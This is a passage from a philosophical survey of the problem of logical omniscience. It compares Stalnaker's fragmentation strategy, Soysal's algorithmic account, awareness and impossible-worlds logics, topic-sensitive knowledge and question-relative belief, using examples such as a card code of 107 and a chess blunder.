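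Behaviour that involves no sentences is harder to accommodate. The philosopher Hartry Field, whom Bjerring and Tang (2023) cite in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, compares two impossible beliefs. One person thinks it possible to trisect a 60-degree angle with ruler and compass, and another thinks that a certain map needs more than four colours. The first reaches for a compass and the second for coloured pencils, and their beliefs about sentences don't easily explain the difference. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* uses a related case from the philosopher Agustín Rayo. A farmer knows how much fencing one side of her square field needs, and she stops loading her cart when it holds four times that amount. She seems to know that a square's perimeter is four times its side, although she may be unable to say so. The paper responds by widening the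 strategy from words to representations in general. The farmer's memory of the field and her view of the cart together carry the contingent information that the cart now holds four times the length she remembers, and she acts on it. This amendment seems right, but it doesn't address the second kind of objection.

### A proof that brings no news

Schwarz's example of a case that is not about words is the digit-sum test for divisibility by 3, which he explained to his daughter. The proof for a number with tens digit a and units digit b is as follows.

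1. To write the digits a and b side by side is to write the number 10a + b. So 57 is 5 × 10 + 7.
2. 10a = 9a + a.
3. The number is therefore 9a + (a + b). For 57, this is 45 + 12.
4. 9a is always divisible by 3.
5. So dividing the number by 3 leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3.

Only step 1 concerns notation, and a ten-year-old who can read "57" knows it already. She also knows that the equation in step 2 holds and that the sentence stating it expresses a truth. The same goes for step 4. A defender of the metalinguistic strategy might say that she learns something new at step 5, namely that a sentence about remainders is true. But that sentence expresses a truth in every world where the earlier sentences mean what she knows they mean. So if her belief state is a set of worlds, step 5 removes none of them.

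Schwarz's other example needs no notation. A poor chess player makes a move that allows his opponent to mate him in two. Somebody could explain to him that the opponent will move a bishop to a certain square, that he must then reply in one of two ways, and that each reply allows a checkmate. He already knew each of these facts. A player who never put a thought about the game into words could make the same mistake. Kipper and colleagues point out that a player may even have a procedure for settling whether any position contains a forced mate, but that it would often take far too long to run.

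Schwarz thinks both people have the information, but not in a form they can act on. Stalnaker would agree, since he wrote in *Inquiry* that someone who learns from a deduction transforms information she has had all along into something usable. They disagree about what the transformation consists in.

### The objection from a single fragment

Stalnaker saw that the metalinguistic strategy alone doesn't escape closure under entailment. Suppose that Ola, Soysal's example of a logic student, knows that each axiom of a system expresses a necessary truth and that the system's rules, applied to sentences that express necessary truths, yield only sentences that also do. Both are contingent facts about language. But it is a necessary truth that each theorem is derivable from the axioms, so this holds in every world compatible with what Ola knows. In all those worlds, each theorem therefore expresses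 a necessary truth. By closure, she knows this of every theorem, however long its shortest proof.

His answer was fragmentation, the idea that Ola may have several belief states that guide her in different situations, as Chip does when he remembers the bank's letter in one setting and his code in another. If she knows one axiom in one state and a second axiom in another, she need not know what follows from the two together. On this account, deducing something means merging the states.

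Soysal objects that Ola's mind need not be divided. Ola can write all the axioms and rules on one sheet of paper, say that she is looking for a proof, and still fail to find it. She has one task, and everything she needs for it is in front of her. Insisting that her mind must be divided because she hasn't found the proof is ad hoc.

Bjerring and Tang turn this complaint into an argument that grants Stalnaker both ignorance of language and divided minds. It has three premises.

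1. Within a single fragment, an agent knows of a few sentences that they express truths.
2. Within the same fragment, she knows some rules of inference, for example that whenever "A" and "if A, then B" express truths, so does "B".
3. What she knows in a fragment is whatever is true in every world that the fragment leaves open.

Suppose she knows that "It rains" and "If it rains, AC Milan's game will be cancelled" both express truths. By premises 2 and 3, "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" expresses a truth in every world the fragment leaves open, so she knows that it expresses a truth. The same argument then applies with that sentence as a premise, and so on to the end of any derivation that uses those rules. Even two sentences and the rules for "not" and "if" yield enormously complex theorems. Fragmentation therefore leaves the agent omniscient about whatever follows from the contents of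 one fragment. Bjerring and Tang raise the same objection to the decision theory for divided minds that Rayo developed with the philosopher Adam Elga.

A defender might reject premise 1 or 2 by supposing that no fragment ever holds both the sentences and the rules. This reply is unacceptable because the theory would no longer describe anyone who is competent at logic. If minds can be divided so finely, nothing guarantees that a person who accepts "Rome is hot" and "If Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" will accept that there are many fountains in Rome.

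A subtler reply weakens premise 2. Ola might know a rule as a general schema but fail to recognise an instance of it, as people often do. For example, someone can know that every sentence of the form A → (B → A) is true without noticing that (p → not-q) → (r → (p → not-q)) has that form. Bjerring and Tang answer that people usually miss an instance because they haven't grasped its logical form, whereas Ola understands the sentences. A more basic difficulty is that whether a string of symbols is an instance of a schema depends only on how the two are spelled, and strings with those spellings could not have been related differently. So if a string is an instance, it is one in every world open for Ola, and given premise 3 she can't fail to know this.

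That leaves premise 3, which a defender should deny. Bjerring and Tang say that everybody in Stalnaker's camp accepts it, and conclude that those who want to model ordinary reasoners have good reason to look at finer-grained theories of propositions. But premise 3 is about what it takes to know a proposition, so one can reject it and still hold that propositions are sets of worlds.

### Having information and being able to use it

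*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a machine for which premise 3 fails. It receives two formulas and applies a rule of inference repeatedly, starting from the first. If it reaches the second formula before its time runs out, it reports that the first entails the second. Given formulas 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, it finishes in time. Given 1 and 3, it needs more steps and runs out of time before reaching an answer. This happens because the machine is slow, not because it is divided into belief states.

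Bjerring and Tang reply to one use of such examples. The machine has its rule as a way of working, and a person might know a rule in that way too. But a student can also know the rule as a fact about which sentences express truths, and for her premises 1 and 2 still hold. So redescribing knowledge of rules as a skill isn't enough. One has to explain why the student can have the information that a theorem is true without knowing that it is true.

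Soysal's account does this by splitting knowledge into two conditions. Ola knows that a sentence expresses the necessary truth if and only if

- the sentence expresses it in every world that her information leaves open; and
- she has an algorithm that reliably outputs "True" when somebody asks her whether the sentence is true, within some limit on time, attention and other resources.

The first condition is the standard model and remains closed under entailment, but the second is not closed. For example, Ola may be able to list the axioms at once but need at least several months to reach a theorem. Soysal counts memory as an algorithm if its source is reliable, so Ola can know that 197 × 49 = 9,653 by multiplying, while her friend Pars knows it because he once memorised the result. Belief works the same way but doesn't require reliability.

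Parikh had already objected to explanations of this kind. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had settled when he wrote. If it is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. If it is false, a single even number refutes it. Either way a short proof exists, so he thought computational difficulty could explain ignorance about an infinite family of questions but not about a single one. This is an objection to measuring difficulty by the shortest proof in any system, but Soysal's limit applies to the algorithm a person actually has, and a person who merely guesses that the conjecture is true has no reliable one.

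The general version of the account replaces "True" with behaviour. To know P, a person must have the information that P and an algorithm that reliably produces actions which satisfy her desires in tasks connected with P. Soysal has a reason, independent of omniscience, for mentioning tasks. Stalnaker defines a belief by the actions that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Because this is the same set of beliefs whichever one starts from, the belief that there is dessert in the fridge would have the same role as the belief that someone was elected president, although only the first leads people to go to the fridge.

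The restriction to tasks also shows where Soysal rejects Soames's argument from closure under equivalence to closure under entailment. Soysal keeps closure under equivalence, so whoever knows the axioms also knows the conjunction of the axioms and a theorem. But Soysal denies that knowledge distributes over conjunction, since the tasks connected with the conjunction need not include those connected with the theorem. Soysal accepts that the ordinary sentence "Ola knows the axioms and the theorem" therefore can't simply mean that she knows the overlap of two sets of worlds, because people who say it credit her with two abilities.

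This account explains the chess player's case without appealing to words. It is a contingent fact that this move now allows mate in two, because the pieces might have stood elsewhere. The player has that information, since it follows from the position and the rules, but has no quick enough way to use it in choosing a move. In pure mathematics Soysal still needs sentences, because without them there would be only one necessary truth to know. Field's trisector remains a difficult case there. One could count work with a compass among the tasks connected with the sentence "I can trisect this angle", but then the choice of tasks explains his behaviour and the fact about the sentence adds little. Soysal also leaves open how to decide which tasks belong to which proposition. If the tasks for a theorem included using it in every further proof, hardly anyone would know any theorem.

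### What deduction changes

Parikh gives sentences a larger role. He begins with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy how long the side of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with side 2. The boy guesses 4, which gives an area of 16, and then 3, which gives 9. With some prompting, he agrees that the side they want is the diagonal of the first square. Socrates infers that the boy had the knowledge in him all along. Parikh says that the boy has come to endorse a sentence, meaning that he would now answer yes if asked whether it is true.

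For Parikh, an agent's state of belief can change when she witnesses an event, hears a sentence or makes a deduction, and a deduction needs no new information from outside. For example, Jane is about to leave the building without an umbrella when she recalls that Jack came in with a wet one, and she concludes that it is raining. On Stalnaker's view, a person who completes a proof learns what a sentence expresses. Parikh's view describes Schwarz's daughter better, since it allows that a person may have known what the sentence expresses all along and that what changes is whether she accepts it.

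Parikh pairs this with a second kind of belief, which an observer infers from an agent's plans. A dog digging for a bone has a plan that succeeds only in worlds where there is a bone in that spot, so the dog believes that there is one. Beliefs of this kind are sets of worlds, and within a single plan they are closed under entailment. Parikh remarks that creatures without language are therefore logically omniscient. Beliefs in sentences are not closed under entailment. Suppose Lois plans to ask Clark about dinner if she sees him. When Superman lands on her balcony, she doesn't ask, because she doesn't accept the sentence "I am seeing Clark Kent".

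The division misclassifies mistakes that involve no sentences. Parikh mentions an agent who plans to buy high, sell low and make money. The plan succeeds in no world, and the empty set is a subset of every proposition, so by Parikh's definition the agent believes everything. If the chess player plans to make his move without allowing a forced mate, his plan succeeds only in worlds where the pieces stand differently or the rules are different. By the same definition, he believes that one of these is so, even though he is looking at the board and knows the rules.

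## How can a logic of knowledge drop closure?

Stalnaker, Soysal and Parikh all keep sets of possible worlds in their accounts of belief, and explain mistakes by adding something else, such as ignorance of language or the lack of a fast enough algorithm. Logicians and computer scientists have more often rewritten the definition of "knows" so that closure no longer follows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to do this. Each starts from Hintikka's model, in which some of the possible worlds are open for the agent, and adds one thing to it.

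### Four definitions of "knows"

Chip has read the code on his card, 107, but hasn't worked out whether it is prime. To keep the models small, suppose that only the actual world is open for him. His code is 107 and prime in that world, so on Hintikka's definition he knows both facts.

The simplest way to drop closure is to list the sentences that Chip knows. On this syntactic approach, the model contains a list for each world, and Chip knows a sentence if and only if it is on the list for his world. His list contains "the code is 107" but not "the code is prime". Closure fails because including one sentence doesn't require including any other. For the same reason, a list can contain "the code is 107 and the card is blue" without "the card is blue and the code is 107". A modeller has to decide what Chip knows before building the model, and so can't use the model to find out anything about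 his knowledge.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a compromise in the 1980s. They use "implicit knowledge" for knowledge as Hintikka defined it, and add a set of sentences the agent is aware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every open world and the agent is aware of it. Chip implicitly knows both "the code is 107" and "the code is prime", but explicitly knows only the first, because the second is not in his awareness set.

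The meaning of "aware" is less clear. Rossi (2025), in *Modelling the epistemic states of non-ideal agents*, points out that different readings lead to different rules. If being aware of a sentence means grasping its concepts, then anyone who is aware of the simple sentences is aware of everything that can be built from them. If it means being able to parse the sentence, then anyone who is aware of a long sentence is aware of its parts, but someone who is aware of the parts need not be aware of the whole. On both readings Chip is aware of "the code is prime", because he understands the question, so the model wrongly implies that he explicitly knows it. To get the right result, "aware" must mean something like "has worked out". The awareness set is then a list of the answers Chip has reached, and the approach is open to Kurt Konolige's 1986 objection that possible worlds are not essential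 to such models, which therefore have no advantage over a plain list. This is nearly right, although the worlds do at least prevent Chip from knowing anything that is false in an open world.

A third definition gives Chip a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when given a sentence, and he knows the sentences to which it answers "yes". Suppose he tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3 and 5. If one of these divides the number and isn't the number itself, the answer is "no". If none does and the number lies between 2 and 48, the answer is "yes", which is correct because every composite number in that range is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Otherwise the answer is "?". Asked whether the code is 107, Chip looks at the card and answers "yes", but asked whether the code is prime, he gets "?". Closure fails because the procedure stops before it works out that 107 is prime.

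This algorithmic model predicts more than a list does. Chip would know that a code of 031 is prime, and if he learned to try 7 as well, he would know that 107 is too. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure sound if it answers "yes" only to sentences that are true in every open world and "no" only to sentences that are false in at least one. If the procedure is sound, the definition is close to Soysal's, on which knowledge requires both the information and an algorithm for using it. But the definition doesn't require soundness, so an agent with a bad procedure can "know" falsehoods.

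The last approach keeps Hintikka's definition but adds impossible worlds. Chip's open worlds are now the actual world and an impossible one in which his code is 107 but is not prime. "The code is 107" is true in both worlds, so he knows it. "The code is prime" is false in the impossible world, so he doesn't know it. Closure fails because the first sentence still entails the second, since entailment concerns only possible worlds, while Chip's knowledge depends on all his open worlds, including the impossible one.

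### Impossible worlds and their rules

Hintikka himself came to favour this approach, arguing in 1975 that some of the worlds an agent has not ruled out may be logically impossible. Rossi gives the example of someone who knows the Peano axioms and wonders whether a complicated theorem is true. If its falsity were not a possibility for her, it would be hard to see why she would look for a proof. People also accept contradictions. Many mathematicians once believed naive set theory, whose principles contradict one another, so there is no possible world in which what they believed is true.

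In 1982 Veikko Rantala gave the semantics its standard form. In a possible world, the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts, so that "P and Q" is true exactly when P is true and Q is true. In an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each compound sentence directly, as if it had no parts. Such a world can make "P and Q" true and Q false. It can also make both P and "not P" true, or neither.

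In 1975 Hintikka had recommended a less radical option, Rantala's earlier urn models. In an urn model, "there is a number such that" means that one can draw such a number from an urn, and the contents of the urn may change between draws. Somebody who makes only a few draws may never notice the change. Rantala called these worlds "seemingly possible", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They suit Hintikka's argument better than the 1982 worlds do, because they explain why a person with limited patience would fail to rule them out.

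### When the definitions are equivalent

In one sense the four approaches can represent exactly the same states of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella, drawing on earlier work by Heinrich Wansing and others, show that for any finite list of sentences, however incoherent, each approach has a model in which the agent knows the sentences on the list and nothing else. This is obvious for the syntactic approach. The algorithmic model uses a procedure that answers "yes" to just those sentences. In the impossible-worlds model, the only open world is an impossible one in which just those sentences are true.

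For the awareness approach, we leave no world open. Every sentence is then true in all the open worlds, since there are none, so the agent implicitly knows everything. The agent explicitly knows whatever is in the awareness set, which can be the list we started with. The four approaches are therefore equivalent only because each can reproduce a bare list. It also follows that no principle about knowledge holds in all the models of any of these approaches, apart from what propositional logic guarantees for any sentences.

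An agent for whom no world is open is strange, but the equivalence fails if at least one possible world must be open. The definitions that use lists and procedures are unaffected because they don't mention worlds. But in 1900 Frege believed the principles of naive set theory, which are not all true in any possible world. If any possible world is open for him, an awareness model can't represent his belief. A model with impossible worlds can, but only if it allows every open world to be impossible.

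Even under the stricter requirement, awareness and impossible worlds differ over beliefs about beliefs. Awareness can vary from world to world. Suppose Chip has one world open, a non-actual one, and is aware of "the code is 107" there but not in the actual world. He may then believe that he believes the code is 107 without believing that the code is 107. Impossible worlds don't allow this if at least one open world is possible, because in that world "Chip believes the code is 107" is true only if the code is 107 in every open world.

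### What changes with probability

Credences make the difference more important, because something has to carry the probability and so at least one world must be open. In the betting example, Chip had credence 0.9 that his code is 107 and credence 0.4 that it is not prime. Three worlds are enough to represent this:

| World | Code | Prime? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 107 | yes | 0.6 |
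| Impossible | 107 | no | 0.3 |
| Possible | 108 | no | 0.1 |

The probabilities add up to 1, as usual. The code is 107 in the first two worlds, whose probabilities total 0.9, and it is not prime in the last two, whose probabilities total 0.4. The model also explains why Chip buys both tickets. He pays $1.28 for the pair and expects to receive $1.30, because he gives probability 0.3 to a world in which both tickets pay.

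An awareness model can't do this. All its worlds are possible, so every world in which the code is 107 is one in which it is prime. If Chip's credence that the code is 107 is 0.9, his credence that it is not prime can therefore be at most 0.1. Removing "the code is prime" from Chip's awareness set doesn't help, because awareness limits what he knows without changing the probabilities of the worlds. It can keep him from knowing that two equivalent sentences have the same probability, but their probabilities are still equal. This is a problem if the numbers are supposed to be Chip's own degrees of belief, though not, as Halpern and Pucella note, if they are objective probabilities.

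But if Chip gives positive probability to a world in which the code is both prime and not prime, his credences that it is prime and that it is not prime can add up to more than 1. If he gives positive probability to a world in which neither claim is true, they can add up to less than 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that, in general, the only law that still holds for the credences themselves is that each lies between 0 and 1.

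### Choosing a definition

Halpern and Pucella advise modellers to choose an approach according to why the agent fails to know. Some agents lack a concept, as when someone considering the possible outcomes of an attack on Iraq can't think of some of them. An awareness model suits this case if the agent is unaware of exactly those sentences that contain a missing concept. Economists have mostly studied this kind of unawareness. Such a model describes the situation from outside, since the agent's own view of it leaves out the outcomes she can't think of.

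Other agents lack time or computing power. If the modeller knows how the agent computes, the algorithmic approach is the natural choice. For example, an eavesdropper may be able to take messages apart and decrypt them when she has the key, but be unable to break the encryption. A modeller can write these abilities down as rules and work out which messages she can extract. If Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, however, she may not know or care how Eve would do it. Alice can then use an awareness model with some worlds in which Eve is aware of the message and others in which she isn't, and give each group a probability.

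Halpern and Pucella think impossible worlds work best when an agent is wrong about what is possible. In their example, Alice doesn't know whether a number n is prime. Intuitively, she should consider at least two worlds possible, one in which n is prime and one in which it isn't, but one of these must be an impossible world. An awareness model could use a single world in which n is prime and Alice is unaware of it. She would then fail to know that n is prime, but not because she considers it possible that it isn't. An algorithmic model would turn "Alice knows that n is prime" into "Alice knows it by this particular test". Their advice seems right for Chip too. He hesitates over a bet on whether his code is prime, which suggests that he considers both answers possible and isn't merely unaware of a sentence.

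### Can impossible worlds explain anything?

Models with impossible worlds can fit any pattern of belief, because one can add any impossible world one likes. In 1984 Hector Levesque made a similar complaint about lists of sentences. One can require that every list containing "P and Q" also contain "Q and P", but the approach gives no reason for adding that rule rather than another. Rossi notes that the complaint applies equally to awareness, because for every awareness model there is a model with impossible worlds in which the same sentences hold. Timothy Williamson has more recently called this fault overfitting, which happens when a theory has so many adjustable parts that it can fit any data. Adding a single world can make any closure principle fail, and can even produce somebody who knows a conjunction but neither half of it. In Chip's case, adding a world in which 107 is not prime seems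 only to repeat that he hasn't ruled this out.

One could limit the choice of impossible worlds by requiring them to obey some weaker logic, but agents would then be omniscient about that logic. Requiring only the obvious inferences leads to a similar collapse. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing how an agent arrives at the worlds. People have a rough description of a situation and, rather than listing possibilities one by one, count as possible whatever fits it, except cases they can quickly see are absurd.

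Suppose that Chip has a second card with the code 221, which is 13 × 17. His description covers whether each code is prime and leaves out how multiplication works, so four combinations fit it:

1. Both codes are prime.
2. Only 107 is prime.
3. Only 221 is prime.
4. Neither is prime.

Only the second of the four combinations is really possible. Chip knows that three are impossible, but not which three. If he has already tried dividing 107 by 2, 3 and 5, and then finds that 7 doesn't divide it either, he knows that 107 is prime and can rule out the third and fourth. A further division by 13 rules out the first. In general, k undecided numbers give 2ᵏ combinations, and more computation leaves fewer. A quick test might show that 3 is prime but be useless for 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1.

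The method also predicts particular contradictions. Halpern and Pucella imagine a database with one rule that permits female students to play sports and another that forbids female faculty members from playing. Someone who generates worlds by applying these rules, without checking whether the two groups overlap, will include a world in which a woman is both a student and a faculty member, and so both may and may not play.

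This is a good answer to the charge that impossible worlds don't explain why an agent goes wrong. But the explanation comes from the description and the test, and the worlds only represent the result. To predict which of the four combinations Chip will reject after a minute's thought, a modeller has to know which divisions he can do in a minute, and an algorithmic model already includes that kind of information.

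### Closure under a condition

Some recent logics avoid this much freedom by making every world consistent and allowing closure to fail only for a stated reason. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic* (Kubono and Tojo 2025), the reason is that the agent can't entertain one of the steps. Kubono and Tojo think Fagin and Halpern's definition still credits people with too much knowledge. In their example, two students have to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. The answer follows from three claims: two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite equal sides are equal, and these two angles add up to 60 degrees. The first student is aware of all three. The second doesn't think of the theorem about exterior angles that leads to the third claim, and is unaware of that claim. Both students implicitly know all the geometry, and the exam question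 has made both aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees". On Fagin and Halpern's definition, both therefore explicitly know the answer, although the second has no way to reach it.

Kubono and Tojo repair this by letting unawareness blur the differences between worlds.

1. In the actual world the two angles add up to 60 degrees, and the angle is 30 degrees.
2. A second world differs only in that the two angles don't add up to 60. The second student can't entertain that claim, so she can't tell this world from the actual one.
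3. In the second world nothing guarantees the answer. Neither student could distinguish it from a third world, in which the angle is not 30 degrees.
4. For the second student, a chain therefore leads from the actual world to one where the answer is wrong, and so she doesn't explicitly know it. The first student can tell the first two worlds apart, which breaks the chain.

In this logic, agents need not explicitly know every logical truth, or every consequence or equivalent of what they explicitly know. But they do explicitly know any of these that they are aware of. For example, someone who explicitly knows P and is aware of Q explicitly knows Q if P entails Q. In general, though, implicitly knowing something and being aware of it isn't enough for explicitly knowing it. Axiom K also holds, since an agent who explicitly knows that P implies Q is already aware of Q. Chip is aware of the word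 "prime", so if arithmetic holds in every world of the model, he knows that his code is prime. Kubono and Tojo don't intend their logic for such cases, and they expressly exclude the case of a chess player who knows the rules but can't find the checkmate.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, start from ignorance instead of knowledge. They adapt an example of Stalnaker's about William III, king of England in the 1690s. William was not ignorant whether England could avoid a war with France. "England can avoid a war with France" is equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France". But it would be odd to say that he was not ignorant whether the longer claim was true, since he had no concept of nuclear war. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore count a person as ignorant whether P if worlds where P is true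 and worlds where it is false are both open, or if the person doesn't grasp what P is about. They treat ignorance of an unknown truth in the same way. For a third kind of ignorance, disbelieving a truth, they require the person to grasp the topic, because nobody can disbelieve what they can't think about.

They then restate omniscience as three principles: an agent who is not ignorant of P is not ignorant of anything P entails, no agent is ignorant of a logical truth, and an agent who is ignorant of one sentence is ignorant of every equivalent sentence. With topics added, all three fail for each kind of ignorance. The first also fails in the standard models, so its failure has little to do with limited reasoning. A perfect logician who knows that it isn't both raining and windy is not ignorant whether it is both, but may be ignorant whether it is windy. The other two failures are more telling,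 because without topics, agents are never ignorant whether a logical truth holds, and equivalent sentences are always alike. With topics, both results hold only for sentences whose topics the agent grasps, so William's ignorance is possible. Chip's again is not, because Chip grasps both "107" and "the 28th prime". Somebody who is ignorant neither whether P nor whether Q is also not ignorant whether "P and Q".

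Closure can also fail for somebody who grasps everything and has made every inference. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. He agrees to the treatment, intending to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance. He knows this is the same as losing them with a 50 per cent chance, but he doesn't intend that. On their view, people intend only what they take to be under their control, and the patient can lower the risk but can't do anything about the risk that remains. A lack of awareness can't explain the case, because he is aware of what he doesn't intend.

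In their logic, an agent intends P if P is true in every world in which the agent's intentions succeed and P is at least a partial solution to the decision problem the agent is working on. Four closure principles are invalid, even for the simplest sentences. Agents need not intend what their intentions logically or necessarily entail, or what is logically or necessarily equivalent to them. Intentions must still be consistent, so no agent intends both P and "not P". Agents intend a conjunction if and only if they intend both its parts. They also intend a necessary consequence of what they intend if it is a partial solution to the same problem.

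In an example that combines these rules, a customer asks a clerk for a ticket for train service (2;13), which leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows the timetable and intends to hand over that ticket, but has no intention about the platform or the time. Soysal blocks Soames's argument by denying that whoever knows a conjunction knows its parts. Khaitovich and Özgün accept that whoever intends a conjunction intends its parts, but deny that whoever intends something also intends every equivalent conjunction. On their account, the clerk doesn't intend the conjunction about platform and time. They treat decision problems as unanalysed objects and leave the modeller to decide which simple sentences help to solve which problem, so the model can represent a clerk who ignores the platform or one who cares only about the platform.

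## Does it help to make belief depend on topics or questions?

William III couldn't know anything about nuclear war, because he had no way of thinking about it. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, build a logic of knowledge around limits of this kind. They ask what follows from the fact that somebody knows something, whatever that person's memory or skill at reasoning. Anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late knows that Jones is late, but a person can know the Peano axioms without knowing every theorem. A model that just lists the sentences a person knows allows them to know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late, while a model that uses a set of possible worlds implies that everybody knows the theorems.

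### Content with a topic

Hawke and colleagues hold that the content of a sentence has two parts, the set of worlds in which it is true and its topic, which is what the sentence is about. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds, but only the second is about triangles. They assume that topics can merge, that one topic can be part of another, and that the topic of a compound sentence merges the topics of its parts, but they don't say what topics are. The word "not" adds nothing to a sentence's topic, so "Snow is white" and "Snow is not white" have the same topic.

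A person's knowledge comes in fragments, which they call frames of mind. Each fragment has a set of open worlds and a topic. A person knows P in a fragment if and only if

- the topic of P is part of the topic of the fragment; and
- P is true in every world that is open in the fragment.

Knowing P, without qualification, is knowing it in at least one fragment. The main results are these:

| If a person... | must the person know... | Answer |
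|---|---|---|
| knows "P and Q" | P? | Yes |
| knows P | "not not P"? | Yes |
| knows "not both P and Q" | "not P or not Q"? | Yes |
| knows P, and P entails Q | Q? | No, because of topic |
| knows P | "P or Q"? | No, because of topic |
| knows P and knows "if P, then Q" | Q? | Only if both are in one fragment |
| knows these in two fragments, then combines them | Q? | No, because knowledge is defeasible |

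Hawke and colleagues defend the role of topic with an example. If Jane is friendly, it follows that she isn't both unfriendly and an admirer of Plutarch. If everyone who knew that Jane was friendly also knew that consequence, they would know something about Plutarch. By the same reasoning, everyone who knew anything would know something about everything.

Topic alone can't explain why people fail to combine what they know. In an example that Hawke and colleagues use, Jones knows that Mary's home is in New York and Fred's is in Boston, and he also knows that Boston is the more northerly city. It hasn't occurred to him that Mary would have to go north to see Fred, although he can think about all of these things. If he knew the three facts in a single fragment, the conclusion would be true in all of that fragment's open worlds and its topic would be part of the fragment's topic, so he would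 know the conclusion too. Fragments without topics are not enough either. If each fragment were only a set of worlds, it would contain every necessary truth, and everybody would know Cantor's theorem about the sizes of infinite sets.

Combining fragments doesn't always produce the missing knowledge, because people can lose knowledge by learning more. Mary knows that her tax return contains no mistakes because she filled it in with great care. In another fragment, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake, and that the report is wrong if the return is correct. The report is in fact a rare error by the accountant. When Mary combines these fragments, she reasonably starts to doubt her return instead of concluding that the report is wrong, so she no longer knows that the return is correct. In the simplest models, learning only removes worlds from the set of open worlds.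 To allow for Mary's case, the logic also lets learning bring worlds back. If B is the set of open worlds and Mary learns Q, the new set contains all the Q-worlds in B and no worlds outside Q, but it may also contain Q-worlds that she had previously ruled out. Unlike Chip, Mary has reasoned well. Her case shows that people may be unable to come to know some of what follows from their knowledge, even by thinking harder.

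### A pair with the same worlds and the same topic

"107 is prime" and "107 is prime or 107 is not prime" are both true in every world, and they are about the same thing. So in this logic, anyone who knows the trivial disjunction also knows that 107 is prime. Hawke and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, anyone who knows that it is either true or not true also knows that it is true.

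They accept, in some cases, Stalnaker's reply that such a person is ignorant only of what a sentence expresses. Someone who knows that roses are red may hesitate over a sentence that puts a thousand negations in front of "roses are red", but only because the sentence is hard to interpret. They don't think the reply works for Goldbach's conjecture, because it is implausible that the conjecture expresses something so easy to know.

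Chip's problem also arises here. He is wondering whether his code is prime, so presumably he knows that it either is or isn't. If he knows this in the same fragment in which he knows that the code is 107, then primeness is part of that fragment's topic, and the code is prime in all the fragment's open worlds, so he counts as knowing that it is prime. Hawke and colleagues themselves say that a person can know that there are 113 guests at a ball and fully grasp the claim that the number of guests is prime, without knowing that the claim is true. Their logic allows this only if primeness is missing from every fragment in which she knows the number. Chu (2023), in *Topic-relevance and Hyperintensional Belief*, makes the same objection to awareness logics, citing a twentieth-century mathematician who was thinking about Fermat's Last Theorem but didn't yet believe it.

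One could separate the two sentences about Goldbach's conjecture by adding mathematically impossible worlds in which the conjecture is false. But someone may also know the Peano axioms together with the disjunction. If the conjecture follows from the axioms, we would need worlds in which the axioms are true and one of their logical consequences is false. Hawke and colleagues are reluctant to go that far, since content might then become as fine-grained as sentences. They suggest instead that "Smith knows P and Q" may mean only that Smith knows each part in some fragment or other. This helps if Smith's knowledge is divided, but not with Soysal's student Ola, who has all the axioms on one sheet of paper and is looking for a proof.

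Jago (2024), in *Belief in Truthmaker Semantics*, can separate the pair without dividing anybody's mind, by replacing worlds with states. A state makes a sentence true only if the whole state is relevant to its truth. A person's total belief state is a set of states, D, and the person believes A if

- every state that makes A true is part of some state in D; and
- every state in D has a part that makes A true.

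Suppose someone believes only that 107 is or isn't prime. In Jago's models, every simple sentence has at least one state that makes it false, even if that state could never obtain. D therefore includes a state that makes "107 is prime" false. This state need not have a part that makes the sentence true, so the person doesn't believe that 107 is prime.

In Jago's account, as in the logic with topics, whoever believes "A and B" believes A, but someone who believes A need not believe "A or B". Unlike in that logic, a person can also believe P and "if P, then Q" in an undivided belief state without believing Q, because D may contain states that make P both true and false. This is an odd explanation for most missed inferences. Jago admits that the account doesn't capture limits of time and memory. A chess player who makes a bad move usually has all the concepts and has combined the relevant beliefs,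 but can't work through enough of the possible replies.

### Belief as an answer to a question

Seth Yalcin, Alejandro Pérez Carballo and, more recently, Hoek (*Questions in Action*, 2022) make belief depend on questions. They treat a question as a partition, a division of all possible worlds into cells that don't overlap. Each cell is a complete answer, and a union of several cells is a partial answer. For example, "What is the code?" has a thousand cells, one for each code from 000 to 999, while "Is the code prime?" has two. A person believes an answer relative to a question and may have no view on other questions.

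This seems to fit Chip's case. The question "Is the code 107?" divides worlds into two cells, the first containing those where the code is 107 and the second containing the rest. "The code is prime" doesn't answer this question, because it is true in only some of the worlds in the second cell. So Chip can believe, relative to "Is the code 107?", that his code is 107, and still have no view on "Is the code prime?".

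Hoek also connects questions with action. A sphinx offers to make Tom rich if he can name an English word that ends in -mt, and he can't. That night he writes home, "I never dreamt that sphinxes were real!" He had an answer to "How do you spell 'dreamt'?", but not to "Which English words end in -mt?". According to Hoek, a decision raises a question if each option has the same payoff in all worlds where the question has the same answer. On this account, to believe an answer relative to a question is to be disposed, whenever a decision raises that question, to avoid any option that is worse than some alternative in every world where the answer is true.

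This also explains how deduction can be useful. Mandy knows that Detroit had more than 200 murders last year, but guesses that Michigan had about 150. After someone mentions Detroit, she connects the two questions and revises her guess. She has no new information about the murders, but she can now use what she already knew to answer a question about the whole state.

### Closure within a question

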